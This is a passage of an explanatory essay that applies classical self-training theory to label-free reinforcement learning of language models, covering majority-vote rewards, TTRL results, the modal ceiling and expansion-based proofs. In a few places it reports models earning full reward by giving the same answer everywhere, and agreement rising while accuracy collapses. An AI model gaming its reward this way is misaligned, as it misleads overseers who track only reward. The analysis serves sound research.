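# What self-training theory predicts for label-free reinforcement learning of language models

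## Self-training and label-free reinforcement learning

In self-training, a machine learning model learns from labels it produced itself. The method comes from semi-supervised learning, where only a few of the examples have known labels. Since 2025, researchers have used the same idea to train large language models to reason without supplying correct answers. The model answers each question many times, and training rewards the answers that agree with the majority.

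Label-free reinforcement learning often improves accuracy, sometimes by a lot. Older theory gives conditions under which self-training should help and describes several ways it can fail. How much of that theory applies to label-free reinforcement learning depends on how closely the two procedures resemble each other.

### The self-training loop

Take a program that sorts images of handwritten digits, with a hundred labelled images to learn from and tens of thousands of unlabelled ones. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, a survey of the field, describe a loop of this kind:

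1. Train a first model, the seed model, on the labelled images alone.
2. Use it to predict a label for every unlabelled image.
3. Keep the predictions that pass a confidence threshold. These are pseudo-labels: predicted labels that training treats as if they were true.
4. Move those images into the training set and train a new model on everything in it.
5. Repeat until no unlabelled images remain, or none pass the threshold.

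Without the threshold in step 3, the model would label the whole pool at once, and retraining on those labels would only teach it to repeat its own predictions, leaving its accuracy unchanged. The threshold is hard to set because a low one lets in wrong labels, while a very high one relies heavily on a confidence score that is itself based on a hundred images. The hundred true labels stay in the training objective in every round.

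Self-training dates back to at least 1965, when *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines* (Scudder, 1965) analysed an "untaught" signal detector that used its own output in place of a teacher. The paper showed that this detector never quite becomes optimal but does almost as well in practice. *Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) applied the method to deep neural networks. It used no threshold, labelling every unlabelled image with its most probable class and recomputing the labels at each update. With 100 labelled digits, the error rate fell from 21.89% to 16.15%.

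### Reinforcement learning without answers

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it does. For mathematics, the ordinary version compares the model's final answer with the known correct one, the gold label, and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Label-free reinforcement learning uses questions without known answers and takes the reward from the model's own outputs. (He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, call it unsupervised RLVR, where RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) In the most common form, one training step on one question goes like this:

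1. The model writes n complete responses, each with its reasoning and a final answer. Each response is a rollout.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each rollout.
3. The most frequent answer wins the vote and becomes the pseudo-label.
4. Rollouts that gave this answer get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.
5. An update to the model's parameters makes the rewarded rollouts more probable and the others less so. The next step starts from the updated model.

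In symbols, let a₁, …, aₙ be the final answers and â the most frequent of them. The majority-vote reward for rollout i is

rᵢ = 1 if aᵢ = â, and rᵢ = 0 otherwise.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran this loop in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* with 16 questions per step and 32 rollouts per question, and they call it by its old name, self-training. They excluded rollouts without a readable answer from the vote. Earlier researchers had also trained language models on their own majority answers, but usually for one round on a fixed batch of responses. Here the loop keeps running, and it takes no more compute than reinforcement learning with gold labels, which needs a similar number of rollouts.

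Step 5 needs a rule for turning rewards into an update. The usual choice is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It scores each rollout against the other rollouts for the same question. The score is the group advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ),

where std is the standard deviation. An older method, PPO, trains a second network of about the same size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a good deal of memory and computation. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, write the contribution of one question x to the update as

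g = Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x),

where π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model gives to rollout yᵢ. A positive advantage pushes the probability of the whole rollout up, reasoning included, and a negative one pushes it down. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the probabilities, and it normally adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

### One question, eight rollouts

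The correct answer to "How many positive divisors does 60 have?" is 12. A model that treats 2² as 2 in the factorization 60 = 2² × 3 × 5 gets 8, and one that leaves out 1 and 60 gets 10.

Suppose five of eight rollouts end in the answer 12, two in 8 and one in 10. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each rollout ending in 12 has an advantage of +0.77 and each of the other three has −1.29. If 12 is correct, as we assume here, a gold label would give the same rewards and advantages.

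Now suppose the model overlooks the square more often, and 8 wins the vote:

| Final answer | Rollouts | Majority-vote reward | Advantage | Advantage under the gold label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 1 | +1.00 | −0.58 |
| 12 (correct) | 2 | 0 | −1.00 | +1.73 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.58 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.58 |

The update reinforces only a wrong answer, and it pushes the two correct rollouts down as hard as the ones that answered 10 and 11. Those last two do get the correct reward, which matters later. If all eight rollouts had agreed, every reward would have equalled the average, so every advantage would have been zero and the question would have contributed nothing to the update, whether or not the shared answer was right.

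*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two possible causes of a wrong vote like this one. The modal answer, which the model would give most often over a very large number of rollouts, may be 12, in which case this sample was unlucky, or it may actually be 8. More rollouts help only if the sample was unlucky. If there are only two possible answers and each rollout has a 60% chance of being right, a majority vote of nine rollouts is wrong about 27% of the time, and a vote of 65 about 5%. If the chance is 40%, the same increase in rollouts raises the failure rate from about 73% to about 95%. How much luck affects the vote also varies a lot between questions. When Wang and colleagues sampled 32 rollouts from a small model for each of 83 competition problems, the answers were nearly unanimous on some problems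 and badly fragmented on others.

Two measures of accuracy recur in this literature. Maj@k is the share of questions whose majority answer among k samples is right. Pass@k is the share with at least one right answer among k samples, so pass@1 is the average accuracy of a single response. In the second group above, two of the eight answers are right, so the model's pass@1 is 25% and its pass@8 is 100%. Its maj@8 is zero because the majority answer is wrong.

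### Certainty rewards

Some methods skip the vote and compute a certainty reward from the model's token probabilities, for instance by giving a higher reward for lower entropy, meaning less spread in the model's predictions for the next token. Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, use the probability π(y | x) that the model gives to its own response. They reason that voting picks the most common answer, so training on votes concentrates probability there, and that maximising Σ π(y | x)², the chance that two samples coincide, targets this concentration directly. Such rewards need no program to extract and compare answers. They are also closely related to classical self-training, since Lee had already shown that training on pseudo-labels acts like a penalty on entropy.

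### TTRL

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, was an early and broad test of the majority-vote reward. "Test-time" means that the model trains on a benchmark's questions, without their answers, and is then tested on the same questions. For each question, the model wrote 64 rollouts for the vote, and 32 of them went into a GRPO update. Training ran separately on each benchmark, for 10 passes on the largest of the mathematics sets and 80 on the smallest.

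The benchmarks were two sets of competition problems (AIME 2024 and AMC), a broader set of 500 mathematics problems (MATH-500) and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. These are the pass@1 scores, in per cent, before and after training for four of the models:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
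| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains are large in mathematics and small in science, with one loss. Training on one benchmark also raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores on the others, so the model was not merely memorising its answers to particular questions. Zuo and colleagues also trained this model on the MATH-500 test questions with the gold answers, which should give about the best score possible, and the label-free run came close to that score.

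Some of the improvement probably doesn't come from better mathematics. When Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B started at 25.9% on the easiest level and 36.3% on the middle one, which is odd if the scores reflect only mathematical skill. Its responses to the easiest questions averaged 2,339 tokens, against a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy on those questions was 71.2%. A model that often reaches the token limit before answering can gain a lot just by learning to finish. Li and colleagues likewise remark that the original Qwen model "often fails to function properly" under direct evaluation. Learning to finish can't explain all of the improvement, though. Qwen3-8B had already been through extensive training of this sort, and it still gained roughly ten points in its long-reasoning mode, with a limit of 32,768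 tokens.

A model that learned only to give its own starting majority answer every time would end up with a pass@1 equal to its starting maj@k. Zuo and colleagues' models exceeded this ceiling. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC, average accuracy after training was more than 20 points above the starting maj@16. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy over 64 samples beat its starting maj@64 on every benchmark they checked. Its majority answers also improved, with maj@64 on MATH-500 rising from 66.4% to 85.2%. So on some questions a wrong majority became a right one, with no outside information about which questions those were. Wilson and colleagues attribute this to updates from other questions, which act on the same parameters.

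TTRL does not show whether these results depend on training on the test questions. Shafayat and colleagues trained on separate problem sets and tested on held-out competitions. At its peak, their method roughly doubled the starting accuracy, and on two of three training sets it matched the peak of training with gold labels.

### Two meanings of "label"

Zuo and colleagues report that at the start of training on AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer was right on 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards matched those the gold answers would have given.

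Both figures measure label accuracy, but in one the label is the answer assigned to a question, and in the other it is the "correct" or "incorrect" assigned to a response. The model's wrong answers to these hard questions were scattered, with the most frequent answer making up only 16.6% of all predictions. When the majority answer is wrong, most other rollouts give different wrong answers, so they don't match it and correctly get 0, as the 10 and the 11 did above. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and attribute much of TTRL's success on hard questions to it.

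The 92% reward accuracy makes the method look better than it is. This model was right about 13% of the time, so giving every rollout a reward of 0 would have been about 87% accurate and taught the model nothing. The errors are also the most harmful kind. When the majority answer is wrong, only wrong rollouts can have a positive advantage, and the majority was wrong on 63% of the questions at the start. High reward accuracy therefore can't by itself explain why training helped.

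The two senses also matter for the theory, much of which assumes that similar examples have the same label. Under the first sense, this assumption looks hopeless because similar questions can have very different answers. For example, 60 has 12 divisors, while 61 is prime and has only two. It is more plausible that similar *responses* tend to be right or wrong together. In the older vocabulary, a "view" is one of two descriptions of the same example, each sufficient on its own to determine the label.

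| Classical notion | If the label is a question's answer | If the label is a response's correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A question | A question together with one rollout |
| Class | One possible final answer, such as 12 | Correct or incorrect |
| Seed labels | None; the pretrained model takes their place | None; the pretrained model takes their place |
| Classifier | The model plus the vote | The rule that compares a rollout's answer with the majority |
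| Pseudo-label | The majority answer | The reward, 1 or 0 |
| View | A rewording of the question | No settled counterpart; perhaps the reasoning and the bare answer |

### Where the match is loose

A digit classifier chooses among ten classes, fixed in advance. The answer to a question can be any number or expression, and an answer of 12 to one question is unrelated to an answer of 12 to another. With an open set of answers, either a correct or a wrong answer can win the vote with far less than half of the rollouts.

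Classical self-training keeps the true labels in the objective, so they constrain the model in every round. TTRL has no true labels and relies on a pretrained model whose majority answer is right often enough at the start. Only the penalty for drifting from the reference copy holds the model near that starting point, and researchers set it low or leave it out. The coefficient was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 for Shafayat and colleagues, while Wilson and colleagues used no penalty.

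The methods also differ in when they assign labels. In the loop that Amini and colleagues describe, an image that passes the threshold leaves the pool and keeps its pseudo-label. In label-free reinforcement learning, a new vote sets the label each time a question comes up (Lee's recomputed labels were a step in this direction). A new vote can correct a wrong label or replace a right one with a wrong one. In TTRL, the majority became more accurate as training went on.

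Label-free reinforcement learning with GRPO nearly reverses the selection order of classical self-training, which takes the most confident predictions first and leaves the doubtful ones for later. In a group of eight rollouts, the absolute advantages sum to 8.0 when four match the majority answer, 5.3 when seven do, and zero when all eight do. The model therefore learns most from the questions where its answers are most divided, which are also the ones where the majority vote is least reliable.

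The deepest difference is probably that the model generates its own training text. An image of a 7 stays the same when the classifier is updated, but rollouts come from the model, so every update changes the examples as well as their labels. Since the reward depends only on agreement, a model can also get the maximum reward by giving the same answer to every question. Some of Shafayat and colleagues' longer runs ended with roughly this behavior.

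## What unlabelled questions cannot reveal

A majority vote shows which answer a model gives most often, but not whether that answer is right, because the correct answer plays no part in the vote. Every proof that self-training works therefore assumes some link between the model's answers and the correct ones, for example that similar inputs share a label or that the most frequent answer is correct. Some of these assumptions are far more plausible than others for reasoning tasks. A short argument shows why no proof could work without one.

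### Two answer keys

Two worlds could have the same questions and the same pretrained model, and differ only in their answer keys. For one question, the correct answer is 12 in world A and 8 in world B.

1. A label-free training run depends on the questions, the starting model and the random numbers behind the sampling. The answer key is not an input.
2. Both worlds therefore produce the same rollouts, the same votes and rewards, and in the end the same trained model.
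3. That model answers 12 with some probability and 8 with some probability, and the two cannot add up to more than 100%. So in at least one of the worlds, its accuracy on this question is at most 50%.
4. Any guarantee of more than 50% has to rule out one of the worlds, and only an assumption about the correct answers can do that.

With ten worlds and ten different keys, the limit falls to 10%. The same argument applies to voting, certainty rewards, and any other reward that depends only on the model's outputs.

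The argument applies to mathematics too, even though a world where 60 has 8 divisors instead of 12 cannot exist. The training loop makes no use of this fact, because no step counts the divisors independently of the model and the reward program only compares answers with each other. If a step did count them, say by running a few lines of code, it would add new information and the argument would no longer apply.

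The argument also works without impossible worlds. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on each of two real questions, and this answer is right for one and wrong for the other. The vote treats both questions the same way, so it rewards the right answer on one and the wrong answer on the other.

### How many labels unlabelled data can save

In classical semi-supervised learning, a few labelled examples may be enough to tell the two worlds apart. The remaining question is how many fewer labels a learner needs when it also has unlabelled examples. *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (Ben-David, Lu and Pál, 2008) studies this in the setting most favourable to unlabelled data, where the learner knows the exact distribution of the inputs, as if it had infinitely many unlabelled examples.

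In the simplest task that Ben-David and colleagues study, points on a line are positive up to an unknown cut-off and negative beyond it. The learner must place its own cut-off so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it misclassifies at most a fraction ε of all points. Without unlabelled data, it can put the cut-off at the highest positive example in its sample, which takes at most ln(1/δ)/ε labels. If it knows the distribution of the points, it can instead pick the cut-off that halves the probability between the highest positive and the lowest negative example, and (ln(1/δ) + ln 2)/(2ε) labels are enough. For an error of 1% with 95% confidence, that means about 185 labels instead of 300. They also prove that no method can do much better for very small errors, so perfect knowledge of the inputs saves at most about half of the labels.

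This is because the shape of the distribution carries no information about the cut-off. The line can be stretched and squeezed until the points lie evenly along it, and any cut-off on the old line is still a cut-off on the new one. So two well-separated clusters make the task no easier unless something besides the data indicates that the cut-off lies between them. Ben-David and colleagues prove a similar limit for unions of intervals, even when the labels are noisy. They conjecture that every class of rules has such a limit, with a constant that depends on the class.

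*Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* (Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi, 2013) largely confirmed the noise-free conjecture for finite classes, but showed that no single constant covers all of them and that the saving in labels can grow without limit for richer classes. *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning* (Golovnev, Pál and Szörényi, 2019) measured the saving in one such case, where each input is a string of n bits and the label is a copy of one of them. If all bits but one are nearly always 0, a learner can find the bit that varies from unlabelled strings, and the number of labels it needs no longer depends on n, whereas without that knowledge the number grows like log n.

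Here the unlabelled data helps under the assumption that the label copies a single bit. When Golovnev and colleagues allowed every possible rule, the unlabelled data did not reduce the number of labels needed.

All of these results compare learners that have at least some labels. A learner that needs half as many labels, or fewer by a factor of log n, still needs some, and label-free reinforcement learning starts with none.

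### When unlabelled data do harm

Unlabelled data can hurt learning if the linking assumption is wrong. Many methods look for a class boundary where the data are sparse. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of two classes that form bell curves of equal width, centred at 0 and 2. The best boundary is at 1, where the combined data are densest.

Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models and Bayesian Networks*, had already explained how this sort of damage comes about. They fit a probability model with parameters θ to examples with features x and class c, where a share λ of the examples have labels. With enough data, the fitted parameters approach the ones that maximise

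λ · E[log p(x, c | θ)] + (1 − λ) · E[log p(x | θ)].

The first term measures how well the model describes examples together with their labels, and the second measures how well it describes the inputs alone. If the model can represent the true distribution, both terms peak at the same parameters, and unlabelled data help by making the estimate less noisy. If it can't, the model is misspecified and the two peaks can lie in different places. Adding more unlabelled examples then lowers λ and moves the estimate closer to the second term's peak, where the model describes the inputs better but may classify them worse.

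In one example, two features are correlated within one class, but the model treats them as independent and estimates only the proportion of the two classes. Labelled data give the true proportion, 60%. With unlabelled data, the estimate shifts to compensate for the false independence assumption, because no other parameter can change, and the error rate rises.

The same thing happened with real data when Cozman and colleagues trained a simple classifier on census records. Adding unlabelled records improved the classifier when it had 30 labelled ones, but made it worse when the labelled set was larger.

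Without any labels, λ is zero and only the second term remains. Citing a 1994 thesis by Castelli, Cozman and colleagues point out that the data may then be enough to split the inputs into two groups, but not to determine which label belongs to which group, so the error rate is 50%. This is the two-worlds argument again, with every label in world B the opposite of the one in world A.

### The condition for a majority vote

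The majority-vote reward relies on the assumption that the modal answer is right. Wang and colleagues worked out how much depends on this when there are two possible answers. For one question, let p be the probability that a rollout is right and m the number of rollouts, which is odd so that there are no ties. Then define three quantities:

- B is 1 if the modal answer is wrong and 0 if it is right.
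- V is the probability that the majority in the sample differs from the modal answer.
- U is the probability that the vote is wrong.

If the modal answer is right, the vote fails only when the sample misrepresents the model, so U = V. If the modal answer is wrong, the vote fails unless the sample misrepresents the model, so U = 1 − V. One formula covers both cases:

U = B + (1 − 2B)V.

Only V depends on the number of rollouts, and it shrinks quickly. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives

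V ≤ exp(−2m(p − ½)²).

With 65 rollouts, each right with probability 70%, the exponent is −5.2 and the vote is wrong at most about 0.6% of the time. (The bound is loose; the exact figure is about 0.04%.) If each rollout is right with probability 30%, the bound on V is the same, but the modal answer is now wrong, so the vote is wrong at least about 99.4% of the time.

Over a whole set of questions, the vote's error rate therefore approaches the share of questions with a wrong modal answer, and more rollouts can't remove this error. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call the matching limit on accuracy the modal ceiling. They add that accuracy can fall as samples accumulate, because larger samples also eliminate votes that were right by luck. Wang and colleagues' bound on the trained model's errors has the same floor, which adding questions doesn't remove. They call this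 part of the error "generally unidentifiable" without outside supervision, since a decisive wrong majority looks just like a decisive right one.

With more than two possible answers, the correct one only has to beat its strongest rival. Vakada, Li and Ji (2026), in *Label-Free Steering*, define the margin Δ as the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable wrong one. For K possible answers and G rollouts, they show that if Δ is positive, the probability of a wrong vote is at most

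(K − 1) · exp(−GΔ²/2).

Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 35% and thirteen wrong answers have 5% each. At 65 rollouts, this formula only shows that the failure rate is below 70%, which is too loose to be useful. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) gives a sharper bound on the chance that a correct answer wins when it is less probable than a wrong one. Swapping the roles of right and wrong answers in that bound gives a failure rate of at most about 0.2%.

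If the correct answer still has a 35% chance but a single wrong answer has 40%, with the remaining 25% scattered, the vote is right about 30% of the time with 65 rollouts and about 3% of the time with 1,000. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that the vote's chance of being right approaches zero as the number of rollouts grows. The model's average accuracy is 35% in both cases, so average accuracy alone doesn't predict whether voting will help. That depends on whether the errors are scattered or concentrated on one answer.

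### Rising agreement, falling accuracy

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, on the 30 competition problems of AIME 2025. Its average accuracy started at 0.8%, and its majority answers were almost all wrong throughout training. The share of rollouts that agreed with the majority still rose steadily towards 100%, while accuracy fell to zero. Because the reward was based on this agreement, the run would have looked successful to anyone who tracked only the reward.

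The model had very little accuracy to lose, so the fall itself is unremarkable. The rise in agreement is more informative, since it shows that the loop runs just as smoothly on wrong labels. Results for the other models on the same problems, in per cent, follow the starting accuracy fairly closely:

| Model | Before training | After TTRL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.3 | collapsed |
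| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.8 | collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.1 | 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 8.0 | 15.2 |

Wang and colleagues also propose a remedy, aimed only at V. Their method trains on pairs of responses, one that agrees with the vote and one that doesn't, and makes more cautious updates when the vote is close. It also stores the responses to any question on which all rollouts agree, and returns to them if a later vote contradicts them. On MATH-500, this store raised the Llama model's final accuracy from 56.3% to 58.4%.

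The method equalled or beat the best existing one in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. That count includes the two combinations, both on AIME 2025, in which every method collapsed. Sampling variation did not cause those collapses, so a remedy for it should fail there.

A model that starts with reasonable accuracy can also get worse. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct began at 39.5% on a set of 1,351 multiple-choice mathematics questions. TTRL lowered its accuracy to 10.9%, while the more cautious method raised it to 45.3%. A good vote at a given moment therefore requires correct modal answers, but repeated training can still go wrong in other ways.

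The modal ceiling can also move during training, as it did in Zuo and colleagues' experiments. On MATH-500, Wang and colleagues' Llama model still solved about 90% of the problems that its majority vote had solved at the start, and also solved some new ones.

### How often the modal answer is right

The most direct recent measurement comes from Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*. They drew 16 responses per question from three open reasoning models on 150 questions from mathematics contests held in 2025 and 2026. The majority was right in 78.4% of cases. A majority of 16 isn't quite the modal answer, but it should be close for most questions. Together with figures from other studies, all for models before any label-free training, this gives a rough picture:

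| Model | Questions | Majority answer right | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | AIME 2025 | close to 0% | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 37% | Zuo and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 65.5% | Vakada and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 73.4% | Vakada and colleagues |
| Three reasoning models | 150 contest questions | 78.4% | Ma and Zhang |

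Whether the condition holds depends on both the model and the questions, so it can hold for a model on one set of questions and fail for the same model on another. It seems to fail more often on science questions than on mathematics. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and found that voting hurt on most of the questions. With a single response, Llama-3-8B got 27.3%, barely above the 25% expected from random guessing. The other, a Qwen model, got 34.2%, so guessing explains less of its result. Neither was a reasoning model, so the study doesn't show whether reasoning models have the same problem.

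When the majority vote is wrong, the right answer is often missing from the model's responses. Ma and Zhang found it among the 16 responses for only 43% of the wrong votes. Asking the same model again seldom helped. Seven or more of eight further responses never agreed on an answer other than the original majority answer.

Programs did better. When the model wrote eight programs and at least six returned the same new answer, switching to that answer corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 cases and made no correct vote wrong. Running the code may supply the kind of outside fact that the two-worlds argument allows, but the experiment doesn't show that execution caused the improvement.

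Vote share carries some information about correctness. Vakada and colleagues sampled 64 rollouts for each of 64 MATH-500 problems and found that majority answers with a larger lead over the runner-up were right more often. Ma and Zhang found that when a majority was wrong, eight new responses from the same model usually failed to agree on any answer, so most of the wrong majorities were probably weak. Both results describe models before label-free training, which rewards agreement directly. In the AIME 2025 run, the vote share ended near 100% on answers that were nearly all wrong.

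How often a model's majority answer is correct before training does not determine how much the model loses by training without gold labels. Vakada and colleagues trained all the parameters of two models on MATH-500, using either majority or gold labels. Qwen2.5-7B reached 77.0% with majority labels and 87.9% with gold labels, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 83.8% and 85.1%. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B had the more accurate majority answers, 73.4% against 65.5%, although Vakada and colleagues suggest that its majority labels were noisier. Something other than the number of wrong labels must therefore explain at least part of the difference.

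### What pretraining supplies

One possible reply is that pretraining has already provided the missing link. Pretraining fits a model to a huge amount of human text, which on well-covered subjects presumably contains the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. On this view, pretraining supplied the labels, and label-free training only draws on them. Classical theory allows for something like this, since some co-training proofs start from a predictor that is only weakly useful.

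The best evidence for the reply comes from *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), which tests whether models are calibrated, meaning that the frequency of their answers matches their accuracy. For example, when a calibrated model's most frequent answer comes up 70% of the time, that answer is right on 70% of such questions. Base models, which have had only pretraining, were close to calibrated when they answered without reasoning first. The tests covered models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and even the small ones were well calibrated.

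Calibration links a model's outputs to the truth on average, but not for each question. If a calibrated model splits 70 to 30 on each of 100 two-answer questions, its modal answer is right on 70 of them. A single response is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and a majority vote over 65 responses is right on about 70 questions, so a model that learned to always give its modal answer would gain 12 percentage points. It would also always be wrong on the other 30 questions, and vote counts can't distinguish those from the 70 it gets right. In this case, pretraining supplies enough information for an improvement, but the two-worlds problem remains for the other 30 questions.

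Label-free reinforcement learning usually has the model reason before it answers, and reasoning first makes base models less well calibrated. On the mathematics sets in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, one of which consists of school-level word problems, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their modal answer was almost always right, although it came up in well under 100% of the responses. These conditions are close to ideal for majority-vote training, because nearly every label is right and there is still disagreement to learn from. The study also finds that further training after pretraining can spoil calibration, and many label-free experiments, including all of Wang and colleagues', start from models that have had such training.

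So pretraining makes the assumption hold for questions well within a model's reach, and for school mathematics it holds more strongly than the vote shares suggest. It held much less well for small models on graduate-level science, and almost not at all for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025. Pretraining could also teach a model the wrong answer if a mistake is more common in the training text than the truth.

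It is impossible to tell from the questions and rollouts alone which of these cases applies to a new set of questions. Gold labels for a random sample of 100 questions would settle it, because they would be enough to estimate the share of correct modal answers to within about ten percentage points. They would not identify which of the unlabelled questions have wrong modal answers.

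## The cluster assumption and expansion

Most classical proofs link inputs to labels by assuming that similar examples have the same label. If they do, correct labels can spread to nearby examples and replace wrong ones. Under favourable conditions, this can guarantee a drop from 15% wrong labels to 6% errors without any new labels. Whether this applies to reasoning depends on what counts as an example and what counts as similar.

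### Clusters and the gaps between them

Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien (2006), in *Semi-Supervised Learning*, define the cluster assumption as the claim that points in the same cluster are likely to belong to the same class. A class may still consist of several clusters. For example, handwritten 7s may form one cluster with a bar and another without.

An equivalent assumption, called low-density separation, is that the boundary between classes lies in a region with few examples. A boundary through a dense region would split a cluster between two classes. With handwritten 0s and 1s, for example, a shape on the boundary would be a very elongated zero, which people rarely write.

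Amini and colleagues trace the confidence threshold of classical self-training to the cluster assumption. If the boundary lies in a sparse region and a classifier makes most of its mistakes near it, predictions far from the boundary are fairly safe to keep. The assumption is false for Ben-David and colleagues' two overlapping bell curves.

### Entropy minimisation

Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, turned the assumption into a training objective. A classifier that models only the probability of each class given the input learns nothing from an unlabelled example alone, because the example is known only to belong to one of the K classes, and the model's probabilities for those classes sum to 1 whatever its parameters are.

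Earlier theory had shown that unlabelled examples carry less information the more the classes overlap. Grandvalet and Bengio therefore added a preference for models with little overlap, which they measured by the entropy of the predictions. With two classes, the entropy is 0.69 for a 50–50 prediction, 0.33 for 90–10 and 0.06 for 99–1. If fₖ(x) is the predicted probability of class k and y is the true class of a labelled example, training maximises

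Σ log f_y(x) over the labelled examples + λ Σ Σₖ fₖ(x) log fₖ(x) over the unlabelled ones.

The term after λ is the negative entropy, so a larger λ rewards confident predictions more. Predictions are least certain at the boundary, so every unlabelled example near it lowers the objective. Moving the boundary into a gap between clusters removes this reduction. A very flexible classifier could avoid the reduction without moving the boundary to a gap, by switching abruptly from one class to the other between two neighbouring examples, so Grandvalet and Bengio also penalised abrupt changes. With λ = 1, the objective is the same as that of a form of self-training.

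The gains were modest even when the assumption held. Across 75 settings with two bell-shaped clusters, the entropy term reduced the average error from 14.9% to 14.1%, while training with all the labels gave 10.4%. The term helped most when the classes overlapped little.

In another test, the true boundary ran through the middle of both clusters. A model that fitted the clusters got steadily worse as the unlabelled examples accumulated. The entropy method did about as well as training on the labelled examples alone, because cross-validation, which tests each setting on held-out labelled examples, chose a λ close to zero. Label-free reinforcement learning with a certainty reward can't make this correction, because it has no labelled examples that could reveal a false assumption. Setting λ to zero would also leave it with nothing to train on.

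### Neighbourhoods, expansion and separation

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, replaced clusters with a weaker condition and proved results that cover deep networks. Their definitions build on each other:

- The transformations of an example x are the inputs that a permitted change can produce from it, such as cropping an image or altering its pixels very slightly.
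- Two examples are neighbours if they have a transformation in common. The neighbourhood N(V) of a set V contains all the neighbours of its members.
- A class i has (a, c)-expansion if Pᵢ(N(V)) ≥ min{c · Pᵢ(V), 1} for every set V that makes up at most a share a of the class. Here Pᵢ(V) is the share of class i that lies in V.
- The separation failure rate μ is the share of examples with at least one transformation whose true label is different.

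With c = 6, the neighbourhood of any small group of dog pictures contains at least six times as many dog pictures as the group. The class therefore has no small isolated pockets, although it can be long and winding, and two of its members can look very different.

Permitting larger changes makes expansion easy to get, because every neighbourhood grows. But it also produces more transformations that change the true label, which raises μ. The conditions are demanding because both must hold for the same set of permitted changes.

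### How correct neighbours outvote wrong labels

Suppose an existing classifier has produced pseudo-labels, and a share e of them is wrong. Wei and colleagues train a new model to match the pseudo-labels and to give the same answer to an example and all its transformations. To illustrate their proof with counts, suppose 150 of 1,000 dog pictures have a wrong pseudo-label, c is 6, μ is zero, and the new model always gives neighbours the same answer.

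1. Say the new model is still wrong on v of the 150 mislabelled pictures.
2. By expansion, the neighbourhood of these v pictures contains at least 6v dogs. At most 150 of those have wrong labels, so at least 6v − 150 have correct ones.
3. The model answers neighbours alike, so it is wrong on those 6v − 150 pictures too, and there it contradicts a correct label.
4. A perfect classifier would contradict only the 150 wrong labels. Compared with it, the new model avoids at most v contradictions and adds at least 6v − 150.
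5. If v is above 30, it adds more than it avoids. The perfect classifier would then fit the pseudo-labels better and be just as consistent, so training would not have settled on this model.
6. So v is at most 30. The same count shows that the model is wrong on at most 30 of the 850 correctly labelled pictures, which makes at most 60 errors in all, or 6%.

The model can't keep a large group of wrong labels without also giving up an even larger group of correct ones nearby.

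The general theorem allows for some failures of separation:

new error ≤ 2/(c − 1) · e + 2c/(c − 1) · μ.

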